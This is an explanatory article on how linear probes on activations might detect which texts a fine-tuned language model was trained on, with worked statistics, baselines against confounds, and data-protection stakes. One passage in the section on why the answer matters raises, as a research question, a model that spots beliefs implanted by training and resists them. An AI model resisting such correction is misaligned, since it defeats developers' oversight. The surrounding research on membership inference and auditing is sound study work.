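# How fine-tuned language models represent which data they were trained on

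## What would it mean for a model to represent what it was trained on?

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Pre-training adjusts the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, on a very large general collection of text. *Fine-tuning* adjusts them further on a smaller, more specific collection, such as a hospital's letters or a few thousand worked mathematics problems. Researchers want to know whether, after fine-tuning, the numbers the network computes on its way to a prediction differ between texts from the fine-tuning collection and comparable texts outside it. They also want to know whether any such difference reflects more than the facts the model has learned.

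In the literature, a *member* is an example from the training data, and a *non-member* is a comparable example from outside it. *Membership inference* is the attempt to tell them apart by examining the trained model. The labels depend on which training data is meant, so a Wikipedia article may be a member of the pre-training data but not the fine-tuning data. For fine-tuning, the natural point of comparison is the *starting checkpoint*, the model as it was before fine-tuning.

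The question is easier to handle with an invented dataset. Suppose a researcher writes a script that makes up 2,000 people. For each person, the script randomly chooses a unique name, a birth date, a birth city, a university, a subject and an employer, and writes a short biography from them. One of them reads: "Ilse Marrow Tandy was born in Cork on 4 March 1971. She went on to complete a degree in geology at the University of Porto, and later worked for a marine insurer." The researcher picks 1,000 biographies at random, fine-tunes a model on those, and holds out the other 1,000.

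Earlier studies also used invented material. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies for 100,000 people from sentence templates. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) adapted their data because no fact in it follows from another, so a model cannot reach a right answer by reasoning. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, invented events instead of people and wrote documents about them in the style of web pages. Inventing the material ensures that the starting checkpoint has not been trained on it. More importantly, the lottery makes the two sets of biographies *exchangeable*, meaning that nobody could sort them from the texts alone better than by chance.

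Deciding whether a text is "in the training data" still requires a rule for what counts as the same text. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) fix a length, a measure of difference and a tolerance, and count a sequence as a member if the training data contain any sequence of that length within the tolerance. At zero tolerance, only exact copies qualify. A more common rule counts a text as a member if it shares a run of *n* tokens with some training document, but Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* that no single *n* works. For example, the eight words "She went on to complete a degree in" come from a template and appear in many of the biographies, members and non-members alike. A rule that requires only eight shared words would therefore count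 many non-members as members, while one that requires the whole text to match would miss a copy with one changed comma.

### Reading a score from the model's activations

Current language models are mostly transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. At each token position the network keeps one long list of numbers, often several thousand of them, and every layer adds its output to that list. The running total is the *residual stream*. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) writes the step from one layer to the next as

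$$\hat r^{\,l-1} = r^{\,l-1} + \mathrm{Attention}(r^{\,l-1}), \qquad r^{\,l} = \hat r^{\,l-1} + \mathrm{MLP}(\hat r^{\,l-1}).$$

Here $r^{\,l}$ is the list at layer $l$. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP, a small network, works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the *readout* turns the final list into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. Researchers look for a trace of training in the intermediate lists, which are called *activations*.

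A list of $d$ numbers is a point in a space of $d$ dimensions, and a *direction* is a vector in that space. To score an activation $h$ with a direction $w$, we multiply the two entry by entry and add the products, which gives a single number, $w \cdot h$. For example, in three dimensions, the activation (2, −1, 0.5) and the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) give a score of 1.2 + 0 + 0.4 = 1.6. If the score tends to be higher for members than for non-members, $w$ is a *membership direction*.

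A *linear probe* finds a direction from labelled cases. The researcher runs all 2,000 biographies through the fine-tuned model, stores the activation at the last token of each, and fits a linear classifier to 1,600 of them, labelled "member" or "non-member". The researcher then tests the classifier on the other 400, half of which are members. This separate test is necessary because, in a space of several thousand dimensions, a linear classifier can separate almost any labelling of 1,600 points, including a random one. The classifier is linear because a more powerful one might compute the answer from raw information in the activations. A linear classifier is more likely to succeed only where the network has already made the answer explicit, although *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge* warns that simplicity does not guarantee this. Researchers have also used linear probes for many other properties.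 *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that separates true statements from false ones by their activations in a middle layer.

The usual measure of a probe's success is *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen member scores above a randomly chosen non-member. The test set of 200 members and 200 non-members gives 40,000 such pairs. If the member has the higher score in 30,000 of them, the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

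### Four properties of one biography

Now suppose a probe gives a high score to a sentence about Ilse Tandy. The sentence may have up to four properties that could account for it:

- its exact wording was in the training data;
- the person was in the training data, in whatever words;
- the model can recall the fact that the sentence states;
- the sentence is true.

For an invented person, truth needs a stipulation. Let the script's own table of draws be the register that settles it. In ordinary training data the four properties mostly travel together, which is why a probe fitted to one of them can easily end up reading another. They come apart in cases like these:

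| Sentence put to the model | Wording in training data | Person in training data | Model recalls the fact | True by the register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A line from her biography, after a single pass over the text | yes | yes | no | yes |
| A new paraphrase of that line, after many passes over varied versions | no | yes | yes | yes |
| A line with a planted error, after equally heavy training | yes | yes | yes, in its false form | no |
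| A line about someone whom the lottery left out | no | no | no | yes |

Exposure without recall is the least intuitive of these cases, and it can occur even after heavy training. Allen-Zhu and Li note that a model may complete "Abraham Lincoln was born in" correctly and still fail when asked which city he was born in. Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023), a companion paper, reports 9.7% accuracy on such questions when each invented person had one biography, and more than 96.6% when each had five rewordings with the sentences in shuffled order. Those were small models trained from scratch, so the figures need not carry over to large ones, but the gap is wide enough to rule out treating "was in the data" and "can recall" as one variable. A right answer is also weaker evidence of recall when guessing works well. In Allen-Zhu and Li's data, always naming the most common city does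 well on the question of where a person worked, because so many of the companies have their headquarters in New York.

It is unclear whether a paraphrase of a training sentence should be labeled a member of the training set. Under a strict rule it is a non-member, although everything it states was in the training data. Existing membership tests, which mostly use the probabilities a model assigns to a text, also give ambiguous results for paraphrases. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), the scores of paraphrased members overlapped with those of both the original members and non-members. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) paraphrased the training set before fine-tuning, which sharply weakened the tests. Both results suggest that such tests respond in large part to wording. A probe on activations may or may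 not do the same.

The distinction between exposure to a text and exposure to a person also applies to work on activations. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned models on questions about people with made-up names. They ran most of their probes on a question about those people that had never occurred in training, so these probes could detect exposure to the person but not to the exact question. They tested for traces of the exact training question in a separate experiment. Exposure also varies in amount and recency, since training may cover one person twice and another fifty times, or one recently and another at the start.

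Planting an error in the training data separates what a model was trained on from what is true, and the clearest examples are false claims about the real world. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) used *synthetic document fine-tuning*, in which one model writes tens of thousands of news articles, textbook passages and papers that all take a falsehood for granted, and another model trains on them. One falsehood was that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F, and another was that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. The trained models often applied such claims in tasks that never mentioned them. A direction that separates claims the model asserts from claims it denies would therefore put the trained falsehood with the asserted claims, while a direction that tracks truth in the world would have to put it with the false ones.

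The phrase "the direction for learned facts" is too vague to compare with anything. Such a direction might mark whether the model has any information about an entity, whether a statement is true, or which answer belongs to a question (Cork rather than Porto, for example). The first, a known-entity direction, is closest in meaning to membership in the training data, because a model usually acquires information about a name when that name occurs in training.

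### From a decodable signal to one that the model uses

Suppose the probe reaches an AUROC of 0.8 on the 400 test biographies. This would show at least that an outside observer can decode membership: given access to the activations and enough labelled examples to fit a probe, they can sort members from non-members better than by guessing. It would not show why the probe works.

A stronger claim is that fine-tuning produced the signal, rather than differences between the texts themselves. Many published datasets take their members from before some date and their non-members from after it, and any model, trained on the members or not, will have different activations for texts about different years. A *blind baseline*, a classifier given only the texts, may then do as well as the probe. A high score is therefore informative only when compared with the scores of matched non-members. For the invented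 biographies, the lottery provides this match, apart from chance differences, and the researcher can confirm it by repeating the whole procedure on the starting checkpoint, where the AUROC should fall to about 0.5. Cooper and colleagues make a similar demand of claims about memorised text. Their extreme case is a prompt that asks a model to repeat a passage, which succeeds as often with new text as with training text and so is no evidence of memorisation.

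The strongest claim is that the model itself uses the signal. For example, the fine-tuned model might confidently name a birth city for Ilse Tandy but decline to answer about a non-member because of where the two activations fall along the membership direction. To establish this, a researcher has to shift the activation along that direction and check whether the next-token probabilities change as expected. A probe is not enough, because networks carry information that their task does not require, as *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found for grammatical properties of sentences. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could read from the activations when a model had trained on a person, but they write that they cannot claim that models use this signal in ordinary operation. *From Representation to Readout* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) scores separately what a linear probe recovers from a layer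 about the correct next token and what the model's own readout gets from the same layer.

Whether the weaker claims justify the word "represent" depends partly on how the word is defined. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange et al., 2026) identifies three usages across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science. In the loosest, a state represents whatever it carries information about, provided the dependence is not spurious, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. The middle usage requires that the information bear on the system's goals or be in a format that later processing could use, which is commonly tested by linear decodability. The strictest requires a causal role in what the system does. A membership signal that survives the blind baseline meets the loosest standard. It also has the format described in the middle one, because a linear probe can read it, but only an intervention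 can show that it meets the strictest.

Philosophers who write about language models tend to use strict definitions of representation. Harding's criteria, which *Representation in large language models* (2025) and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) both discuss, require that an activation pattern carry information about a property, that the system use that information, and that the pattern be capable of error. For membership in the training data, an error would be something like a false memory, where a text the model wasn't trained on produces the activation pattern of a trained text and the model then treats it as familiar. Both works treat the error condition as less necessary but keep some form of the use condition.

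A model may represent what it was trained on even if a probe fails to detect it. An AUROC of 0.5 shows only that this probe, at this layer and with this much data, did no better than chance. Similarly, Cooper and colleagues note that a text may have been in the training data even if no prompt gets the model to reproduce it.

### Why the answer matters

European data protection law applies only to personal data, so it matters whether a model trained on such data is itself anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, says in Opinion 28/2024 that such models "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous" (quoted in Varytimidou, *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models*). Slides from the EDPB (2025) list resistance to membership inference as one of the things to test when a developer claims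 anonymity. Fine-tuned models are a particular concern because their training sets are often small and sensitive. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) argue that earlier tests understated how much these models reveal about their training data. Whether or not a hospital's model uses the membership signal, the risk to a patient whose letters it was trained on depends on whether somebody else can read that signal and whether it reveals her presence in the data even when the wording has changed.

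Test questions in training data pose a different problem, because a benchmark score is a poor measure of ability if the model trained on the questions. Dai and colleagues describe how benchmark problems can end up in the pool of prompts for later stages of training. A search for exact copies misses reworded questions. A probe that actually detects whether the model can produce the answer would make the opposite mistake and flag every question the model can easily answer, including ones it never trained on.

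The strongest claim matters when developers edit a model's beliefs by training. This technique is no longer limited to cake recipes. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic trains its Claude models on synthetic documents about the principles it wants them to follow. Krasheninnikov and colleagues ask whether a model that had spotted one implanted belief could find the others by when they were implanted, and then resist them. The model could do this only if it used the signal. If the signal is merely decodable, only people with access to the activations could use it, to check which of the model's beliefs came from a recent round of training.

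## How is a membership direction estimated?

The researcher runs the lottery before any training. To study exposure to people, the researcher should draw people, so that the fine-tuning data contain either all the sentences about Ilse Tandy or none of them. If the researcher drew single sentences instead, most people would have some sentences in the data and some outside it, and "member" could describe only a sentence, not a person. After fine-tuning, the researcher freezes the weights and collects activations for texts about both the included and the excluded people.

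Krasheninnikov and colleagues did this on a larger scale. They took question-and-answer pairs about 16,000 famous people, gave each person a random alias, and divided the people among successive stages of fine-tuning. Most of their probes distinguish people in an early stage from people in a later one. The estimation works in the same way, although this distinction is not quite membership.

### Choosing the text, the token and the layer

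The choice of text to run through the model matters most because it determines what a positive result means. One option is the exact training text. In *LUMIA*, Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2024) ran the member and non-member texts themselves through the model. A probe on such activations may detect the wording, the person described, or both. The text also contains the answers, so an activation after "Cork" may reflect how well the model predicted that word.

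A new question about the same person removes the familiar wording. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' unseen questions, such as "What does [alias] mean?", only the alias was familiar, and most of their experiments also left out the answer. A third option is to cut a training sentence short, at "Ilse Marrow Tandy was born in", and read the activation at "in". The wording is still familiar, but the model has not yet received the answer. The activation therefore can't reflect how unexpected the answer is, though it may well reflect the answer the model is about to give.

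Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained probes to tell which of two training stages had contained an exact question. Every person appeared in both stages, with different questions in each, and the probes were right about 60% of the time. Probes that separated people seen earliest in training from those seen latest were right more than 90% of the time, even with an unseen question. The gap suggests that training can leave a much stronger trace of a person than of one particular question about them. It does not show that exact texts are worse for detecting membership, because only the first test equalised exposure to the person.

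The researcher next chooses which token to probe. The token "Ilse" alone doesn't identify which Ilse is meant, so a probe there should fail. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiments, probes detected nothing until after the first tokens of the alias, and worked best at its last token and at the last token of the prompt. All their aliases had the same number of tokens, so a given position always held the same part of the question. Real names vary in length, so the researcher has to find the last token of each name separately.

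Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, ran an experiment to choose which token's activations to use. They copied activations from a run on a true statement into a run on a matching false one, and looked for the places where this changed the model's true-or-false answer. One such place was the end of the statement, including the full stop. When they used activations from the last word instead of the full stop, the statements sometimes clustered mainly by that word, with all those ending in "China" together. Biographies that end with an employer's name could likewise cluster by employer.

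Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues avoided choosing a token by averaging over all of them, which can dilute a signal present at only a few. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) found in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that, for truth and sentiment in three models, using the last token separated the groups better than taking the maximum over all tokens.

The last choice is which layer to use. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found the strongest signal in the second half of a 16-layer model. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) picked the layer where the variance between true and false statements was largest relative to the variance within each group. This criterion uses the labels, so the researcher should compute it only on the people reserved for fitting the probe.

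### Fitting the direction

Once these choices are made, the researcher has 1,600 activations $h_i$ for fitting, 800 from members ($y_i = 1$) and 800 from non-members ($y_i = 0$). The simplest estimate of a membership direction is the *difference of means*,

$$w_{\text{dm}} = \hat\mu_1 - \hat\mu_0,$$

where $\hat\mu_1$ is the members' average activation and $\hat\mu_0$ the non-members'. It points from the centre of one cloud of points to the centre of the other and ignores the shape of the clouds.

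*Logistic regression* instead converts the score into a probability of membership, $p_i = 1/(1+e^{-(w\cdot h_i+b)})$, and looks for the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

$$-\sum_i \big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big] + \frac{1}{2C}\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

The sum is large when the probe is confident and wrong. The last term keeps $w$ short, and a smaller $C$ gives it more weight. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used $C = 0.1$.

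The *linear discriminant* corrects the difference of means for the spread within each group:

$$w_{\text{lda}} = \Sigma_W^{-1}(\hat\mu_1 - \hat\mu_0).$$

The within-group covariance matrix $\Sigma_W$ measures how much activations vary around their own group's mean in each coordinate, and which coordinates vary together. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to noisy coordinates.

For example, suppose activations have two coordinates. Members exceed non-members by 1 on average in the first coordinate and by 0.5 in the second. Within each group, the coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances of 4 and 1. The difference of means is (1, 0.5). The discriminant divides each difference by its variance, which gives (1/4, 0.5/1), or (0.25, 0.5). It gives the second coordinate twice the weight of the first because the first is noisier. The two vectors are 37 degrees apart. If the activations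 are normally distributed within each group, the difference of means has an AUROC of 0.67 and the discriminant has an AUROC of 0.69.

The two vectors point the same way when the spread within the groups is equal in all directions, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression also finds the discriminant's direction, given unlimited data from two normal distributions with the same covariance.

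Real activations are unlikely to meet these conditions, and the data are never unlimited. If each activation has 4,096 coordinates, 1,600 texts cannot determine the covariance matrix, and the estimate has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker therefore use

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}(\hat\mu_1 - \hat\mu_0),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ a positive number. A very large $\lambda$ gives back the difference of means. With a very small one, the result approaches a direction along which all the members used for fitting have one score and all the non-members another. Such a direction separates the fitting data perfectly and may be worthless for new people. A sensible $\lambda$ also depends on the model. Sadeghi and Becker express it as a multiple of the average within-group variance per coordinate, which was about 0.01 in their Llama model and between 4,000 and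 7,000 in Gemma.

Logistic regression has a similar difficulty. When a plane can separate the two groups completely, which is easy in 4,096 dimensions, weakening the penalty moves $w$ towards the separator with the widest margin. Marks and Tegmark point out that this separator can miss the feature of interest. Their example is about truth, but it also applies to membership. Suppose the model represents membership along one direction and the length of a name along another that is not at right angles to it. Logistic regression tilts $w$ away from the membership direction to reduce interference from name length. The difference of means does not tilt, and because the lottery balances name length between the groups, it recovers the membership direction if there are enough data.

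The correction usually helps when the goal is to detect a property. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments on truth and sentiment, the best corrected directions reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while the difference of means reached 0.60 to 0.89. Krasheninnikov and colleagues plotted their activations along both kinds of axis, and the logistic axis separated the training stages more cleanly. However, a direction that detects a property well need not match the pattern by which the groups differ. Sadeghi and Becker show that multiplying the ideal discriminant by the overall covariance of the activations gives the difference of means. Anyone comparing a membership direction with a fact direction should therefore estimate both with the same formula.

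### From scores to an AUROC

The researcher then scores the 400 people who were not used to fit the probe. Suppose the members' scores average 0.6 higher than the non-members', with a standard deviation of 1.2 within each group. The standardised gap, $d'$, is 0.6/1.2 = 0.5.

To convert this into an AUROC, pick one member and one non-member at random. If the scores are normally distributed, the difference between the two is also normal, with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of $1.2\sqrt{2} \approx 1.70$. The member has the higher score whenever the difference is positive, so

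$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt 2}\right) = \Phi(0.354) \approx 0.64,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. With a cut-off halfway between the two means, the same gap gives an accuracy of $\Phi(0.25)$, or about 60%. On these assumptions, the 60% that Krasheninnikov and colleagues found for exact questions corresponds to a gap of about half a standard deviation, and 90% corresponds to about 2.6.

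A low score can also come from a poor estimate of a real direction. For example, if all 4,096 coordinates vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and fine-tuning shifts the members by 0.5 along one direction, the true direction would have an AUROC of 0.64. With 800 people in each group, the difference of means would have a sampling error of about 0.05 in each coordinate. These errors would combine into a vector of length 3.2, more than six times the length of the real shift. The estimated direction would score only about 0.52 on new people, which a test on 400 people could not distinguish from guessing. Real activations are less uniform, but estimating the direction of a weak signal may still require many more people than a first experiment includes.

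### Splitting by person and choosing among layers

If the dataset has several texts about each person, all of a person's texts must go in either the fitting set or the test set. Sentences about Ilse Tandy, for example, have similar activations because they all contain her name. A probe fitted to four of them, each labelled "member", can give the fifth a high score because it contains her name. This could happen even on the starting checkpoint, before any fine-tuning.

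Krasheninnikov and colleagues split their data 80:20 by person for this reason and repeated the split five times. Dai and colleagues, who worked with mathematics problems, kept all the tokens of a problem in the same fold. Paraphrases of one text should also stay in the same fold. Bürger and colleagues, in their work on truth, used a harder test by holding out a whole topic. The equivalent for the biographies would be to fit the probe on sentences about some people's birthplaces and test it on sentences about other people's employers.

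Reporting the best of many layers inflates the score even when the split is sound. With 200 members and 200 non-members in the test set, the AUROC of a useless probe varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.03. The best of 16 useless, independent probes would average about 0.55. The real inflation is smaller because probes on neighbouring layers are far from independent, as each layer adds its output to the same running total. Searching over token positions as well, or using a small test set, increases the inflation. Dai and colleagues tried a membership probe on 64 problems at a time, half of them members. Before any of their fine-tuning, its AUROC ranged from 0.29 to 0.55 across layers, so reporting only the best layer would have given a score of 0.55. After fine-tuning, the range was 0.30 to 0.55. They drew no conclusion from these probes.

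Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues fitted a probe at each layer (a small neural network, though they call it linear) and reported the highest AUROC. They describe an 80:20 split into training and validation data, and mention no third set for choosing the layer. Most of their text datasets had 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, which leaves 200 of each for validation, and they averaged over three repetitions. Choosing the highest score therefore probably inflates the AUROC by no more than a few hundredths. That matters for scores near 0.6, their threshold for a successful attack, but hardly at all for scores above 0.9.

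One remedy is to fix the layer in advance. Sadeghi and Becker chose a layer about 44% of the way through each model before running their experiments. When they later tried ten depths, the AUROC at the chosen layer was within 0.004 of the best layer's, averaged over the properties they studied. Another remedy is to choose the layer using one set of people and test on a new set. Krasheninnikov and colleagues show the accuracy for every combination of layer and token, so readers can check whether accuracy is also high at neighbouring layers and tokens.

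### Checking that the direction is stable

Another sample of people would have given a somewhat different vector. To estimate how different, the researcher can use a *bootstrap*. Each round draws 800 members with replacement from the original 800, so some people appear more than once and others not at all, then does the same for the non-members and fits the direction again. After a hundred rounds, the average cosine between pairs of the resulting vectors measures their agreement. A cosine of 1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. The draw should follow the same grouping as the split, so if a person is drawn twice, all of their texts are included twice. Sadeghi and Becker likewise resampled each question together with all its answers.

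Dai and colleagues applied this method to differences of means at one layer, with 100 resamples of 32 text pairs. After ordinary fine-tuning, the average cosine was 0.96. They also tried attacks that use reinforcement learning to train the model further to reconstruct the texts. For the directions this training produced, the average cosine was between 0.44 and 0.54.

Pure noise gives a cosine of about 0.5 between resampled directions, because the resamples share data. The number of times a person appears in a resample averages 1, and its square averages about 2. In thousands of dimensions, the random deviations of different people are often nearly at right angles. The inner product of two resampled directions is then proportional to 1 × 1 and the squared length of each to 2, so the cosine is about 1/2. The reinforcement-learning directions, with a cosine of 0.5, are therefore no more stable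 than noise, which supports Dai and colleagues' conclusion that they could not recover a consistent direction. Such a direction could still exist, since a weak signal estimated from 32 pairs would give about the same cosine.

The *split-half cosine* is easier to interpret because noise alone gives a value near 0. The researcher divides the people into two halves, fits a direction to each, and takes the cosine between the two directions. By the same reasoning as before, a bootstrap value of 0.96 corresponds to a split-half cosine of about 0.92, so the direction from ordinary fine-tuning is stable on either measure.

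Any systematic difference between the two sets of texts would produce a stable direction, so stability alone does not show that a direction represents membership. Resampling the activations of one fine-tuned model also cannot show whether another training run would produce the same direction, which requires repeating the fine-tuning. Krasheninnikov and colleagues repeated it with new random aliases and compared the probes from the two runs, each of which separated early people from late ones. The cosines between the probes were clearly different from zero, and they fell to about zero when the probes for one run were trained on random labels.

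## Which baselines show that a probe reads training exposure and not differences between texts?

Developers rarely publish the data used to train their largest models, so researchers cannot hold out a random part of it. Datasets for testing membership inference have therefore often sorted texts by date. WikiMIA, a well-known example, takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages from 2023 onwards.

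Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed that a classifier can tell these two sets apart without a language model. They trained one based only on which words a text contains. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of the non-members, it identified 94.7% of the members, while the best published test, which used a language model, identified 43.2%. Checking whether every date in the text fell before 2023 identified 52.3%. On all eight datasets they examined, a classifier without access to the model did at least slightly better than the best published test.

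In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan and colleagues removed the difference in dates. They tested the Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile, a public collection with a held-out set. With members from the training set and non-members from the held-out set, none of five common tests reached an AUROC of 0.6 in any domain except computer code. They then replaced the held-out Wikipedia pages with pages created from August 2023 onwards. For the largest model, the best test's AUROC rose from 0.58 to 0.80, although the model was the same and the members still came from the Pile. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) also traced the success of a leading test to the dates of the texts.

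These results concern pre-training and tests based on a model's outputs. A probe is even more vulnerable to this problem because it is fitted to labelled texts and can learn any difference between them, and activations contain plenty of information about topic and style. But researchers who fine-tune a model can randomly choose its training texts, and they still have the starting checkpoint.

### Choosing the non-members

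When a lottery assigns people to the member and non-member sets, the sets differ only by chance. For example, a slightly larger share of members than non-members may have studied in Porto. But each person's label is drawn separately, so a chance pattern among the people used to fit the probe does not, on average, recur among the people used to test it.

This protection lasts only if both sets are processed the same way afterward. Das and colleagues examined a dataset of Project Gutenberg books whose creators had limited both members and non-members to works published between 1850 and 1910. But Project Gutenberg had changed the preface it adds to each book, including the ending of a link from ".htm" to ".html". A blind classifier that searched for such fragments identified 55.1% of the members while flagging 1% of the non-members. Given only the text of the books, it still identified 16.6%.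 A researcher who cleans or reformats the biographies before training must therefore do the same to the ones left out.

When the training texts were not selected at random from a larger pool, researchers usually compare them with texts from the same domain that were not used in training, such as other letters from the same hospital. This removes large differences in topic but may leave differences in date or authorship. Das and colleagues found that scientific articles from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February 2023 to contain "GPT-4" or a term from the template of a conference with a March deadline.

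Duan and colleagues suggest checking whether candidate non-members are comparable to members by calculating the share of each text's seven-word runs that also occur in the training data. The average was more than 30% for Wikipedia pages held out of the Pile, but 13.9% for the later pages. A set of non-members with much lower overlap than a held-out sample is probably from a different distribution. Selecting non-members for low overlap, to be surer that they are unseen, creates the same mismatch. When Duan and colleagues did this with biomedical articles, the AUROC of a simple test rose from 0.51 to 0.78 because they had picked the texts least like the training data.

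Some researchers instead make each non-member by changing one word of a member. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, measured what this comparison detects. The pre-training data of the OLMo-2 and Pythia model families is public, and a public index gives the exact number of times any sentence occurs in it. Nik Khah took 92 sentences from the middle of six novels, replaced one word in each with a near-synonym, and confirmed that none of the edited sentences occurred in OLMo-2's main pre-training data. OLMo-2 models assigned a higher probability to the original sentence in at least 92% of the pairs.

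If memory of the sentence caused this preference, the preference should be stronger for sentences with more copies in the training data. In the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter models, it was about the same for sentences with fewer than ten copies as for those with hundreds. In the 13-billion-parameter model, it rose with the number of copies, but within the margin of error. The models seem mostly to have preferred the author's choice of word. For example, "quite a week" is more probable than "rather a week" whether or not a model has memorised Jane Austen. For twelve famous lines, with a median of about 1,200 copies, the preference was stronger and grew with model size, so memory may play a part there.

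Invented biographies avoid the problem of word choice because a script picks each birthplace at random, so "Cork" fits the sentence no better than "Porto" does. But replacing "Cork" with "Porto" in Ilse Tandy's biography would create a false statement about a person the model has trained on, and a probe that separated the two versions could be detecting recall of her birthplace. A better non-member is a true sentence about an invented person who was randomly excluded from the training data.

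### Why the starting checkpoint is a stronger baseline than word counts

A blind baseline is still worth running after a lottery, because it can expose a mistake in the processing. The researcher fits a classifier to word counts or short strings of characters, using the same split of people as the probe. The split affects this classifier's score too. Das and colleagues' word classifier reached an AUROC of 0.91 on a dataset of book passages, but only 0.80 when no author appeared in both the fitting and the test data.

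A blind baseline near 0.5 is reassuring, but when the baseline is higher, a probe that beats it is only weak evidence of a training trace. Suppose the members are Wikipedia pages from 2016 and the non-members are pages from 2023. A word-count classifier scores 0.80 and a probe on the fine-tuned model scores 0.88. The probe may be using information that word counts miss, such as the fact that a certain footballer was still a child in 2016, or a style of writing that became common later. The extra 0.08 could come entirely from such differences between the texts.

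*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) used simulated activations to show that a text-only baseline can also mislead when it has too many features. The simulated sets of texts differed on the surface, but the activations contained no trace of training. Braun subtracted the baseline's accuracy from the probe's and tested whether the largest difference across layers exceeded chance. When the baseline had 96 features, the same as the number of coordinates in the activations, the test gave false positives 3% of the time. With 1,200 features, the rate was 98.8%. The larger baseline had to estimate more coefficients from the same number of items, so its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.57 and the probe could beat it more easily. Word-count baselines often have thousands of features.

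The starting checkpoint is a useful baseline because it has the same architecture as the fine-tuned model, the same number of activation coordinates, and nearly the same knowledge of language. If a probe scores 0.88 on both models, its score on the fine-tuned model is not evidence that it reads training exposure. If it scores 0.5 on the starting checkpoint, a linear probe at that layer could not detect whatever differences exist between the texts before the model trained on the members.

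The researcher must fit a new probe to the starting checkpoint's activations, using the same layer, token and formula. Reusing the fine-tuned model's probe is not enough, because fine-tuning may have rotated the direction that marks a difference between the texts. The old probe would then score 0.5 on the starting checkpoint even though a new one would do well.

A probe can score 0.5 on the starting checkpoint and still read differences between texts after training if the non-members are badly chosen. Suppose a model trains on letters from one hospital and the non-members come from another. Before training, the model may barely represent the first hospital's abbreviations for its wards. Afterwards it may represent them clearly, and a probe could use them to recognise any letter from that hospital, including letters outside the training data. Only randomly choosing which letters to train on,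 or taking non-members from the same hospital, would remove this explanation.

The comparison between checkpoints also has a margin of error. Suppose the AUROC is 0.52 before fine-tuning and 0.58 afterwards, with 200 members and 200 non-members in the test set. Each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.03. If the errors were independent, the difference of 0.06 would have a standard error of about 0.04, so it could easily be chance. The errors are probably correlated, since the same people appear in both tests. To allow for this, the researcher can resample the people and recompute both AUROCs each time. Another option is a difference-in-differences, which compares how much the probe scores changed for members and for non-members.

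### Shuffled labels and control tasks

A probe can also score above chance because of a fault in the procedure, such as a text that appears in both the fitting and the test data. To check for this, the researcher shuffles the "member" and "non-member" labels, refits the probe, and repeats this many times. If 4 of 1,000 shuffles give a score at least as high as the score with the true labels, the p-value is (1 + 4)/(1 + 1,000), or about 0.005.

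Refitting is essential because part of the uncertainty lies in the probe itself. It can be slow, but Braun uses a shortcut. Ridge regression, which fits a linear probe by least squares with a penalty on long vectors, gives predictions of the form

$$\hat u = \Pi\, \tilde y,$$

where $\tilde y$ lists the labels as +1 or −1 and $\hat u$ lists the scores of the held-out items. The matrix $\Pi$ depends on the activations and on how the researcher divides the data, but not on the labels. After computing $\Pi$ once, the researcher can get the predictions of a refitted probe for each new shuffle with a single multiplication. With 1,000 items in each set, 2,000 shuffles took 2.4 seconds, where refitting from scratch would have taken about 1.9 hours.

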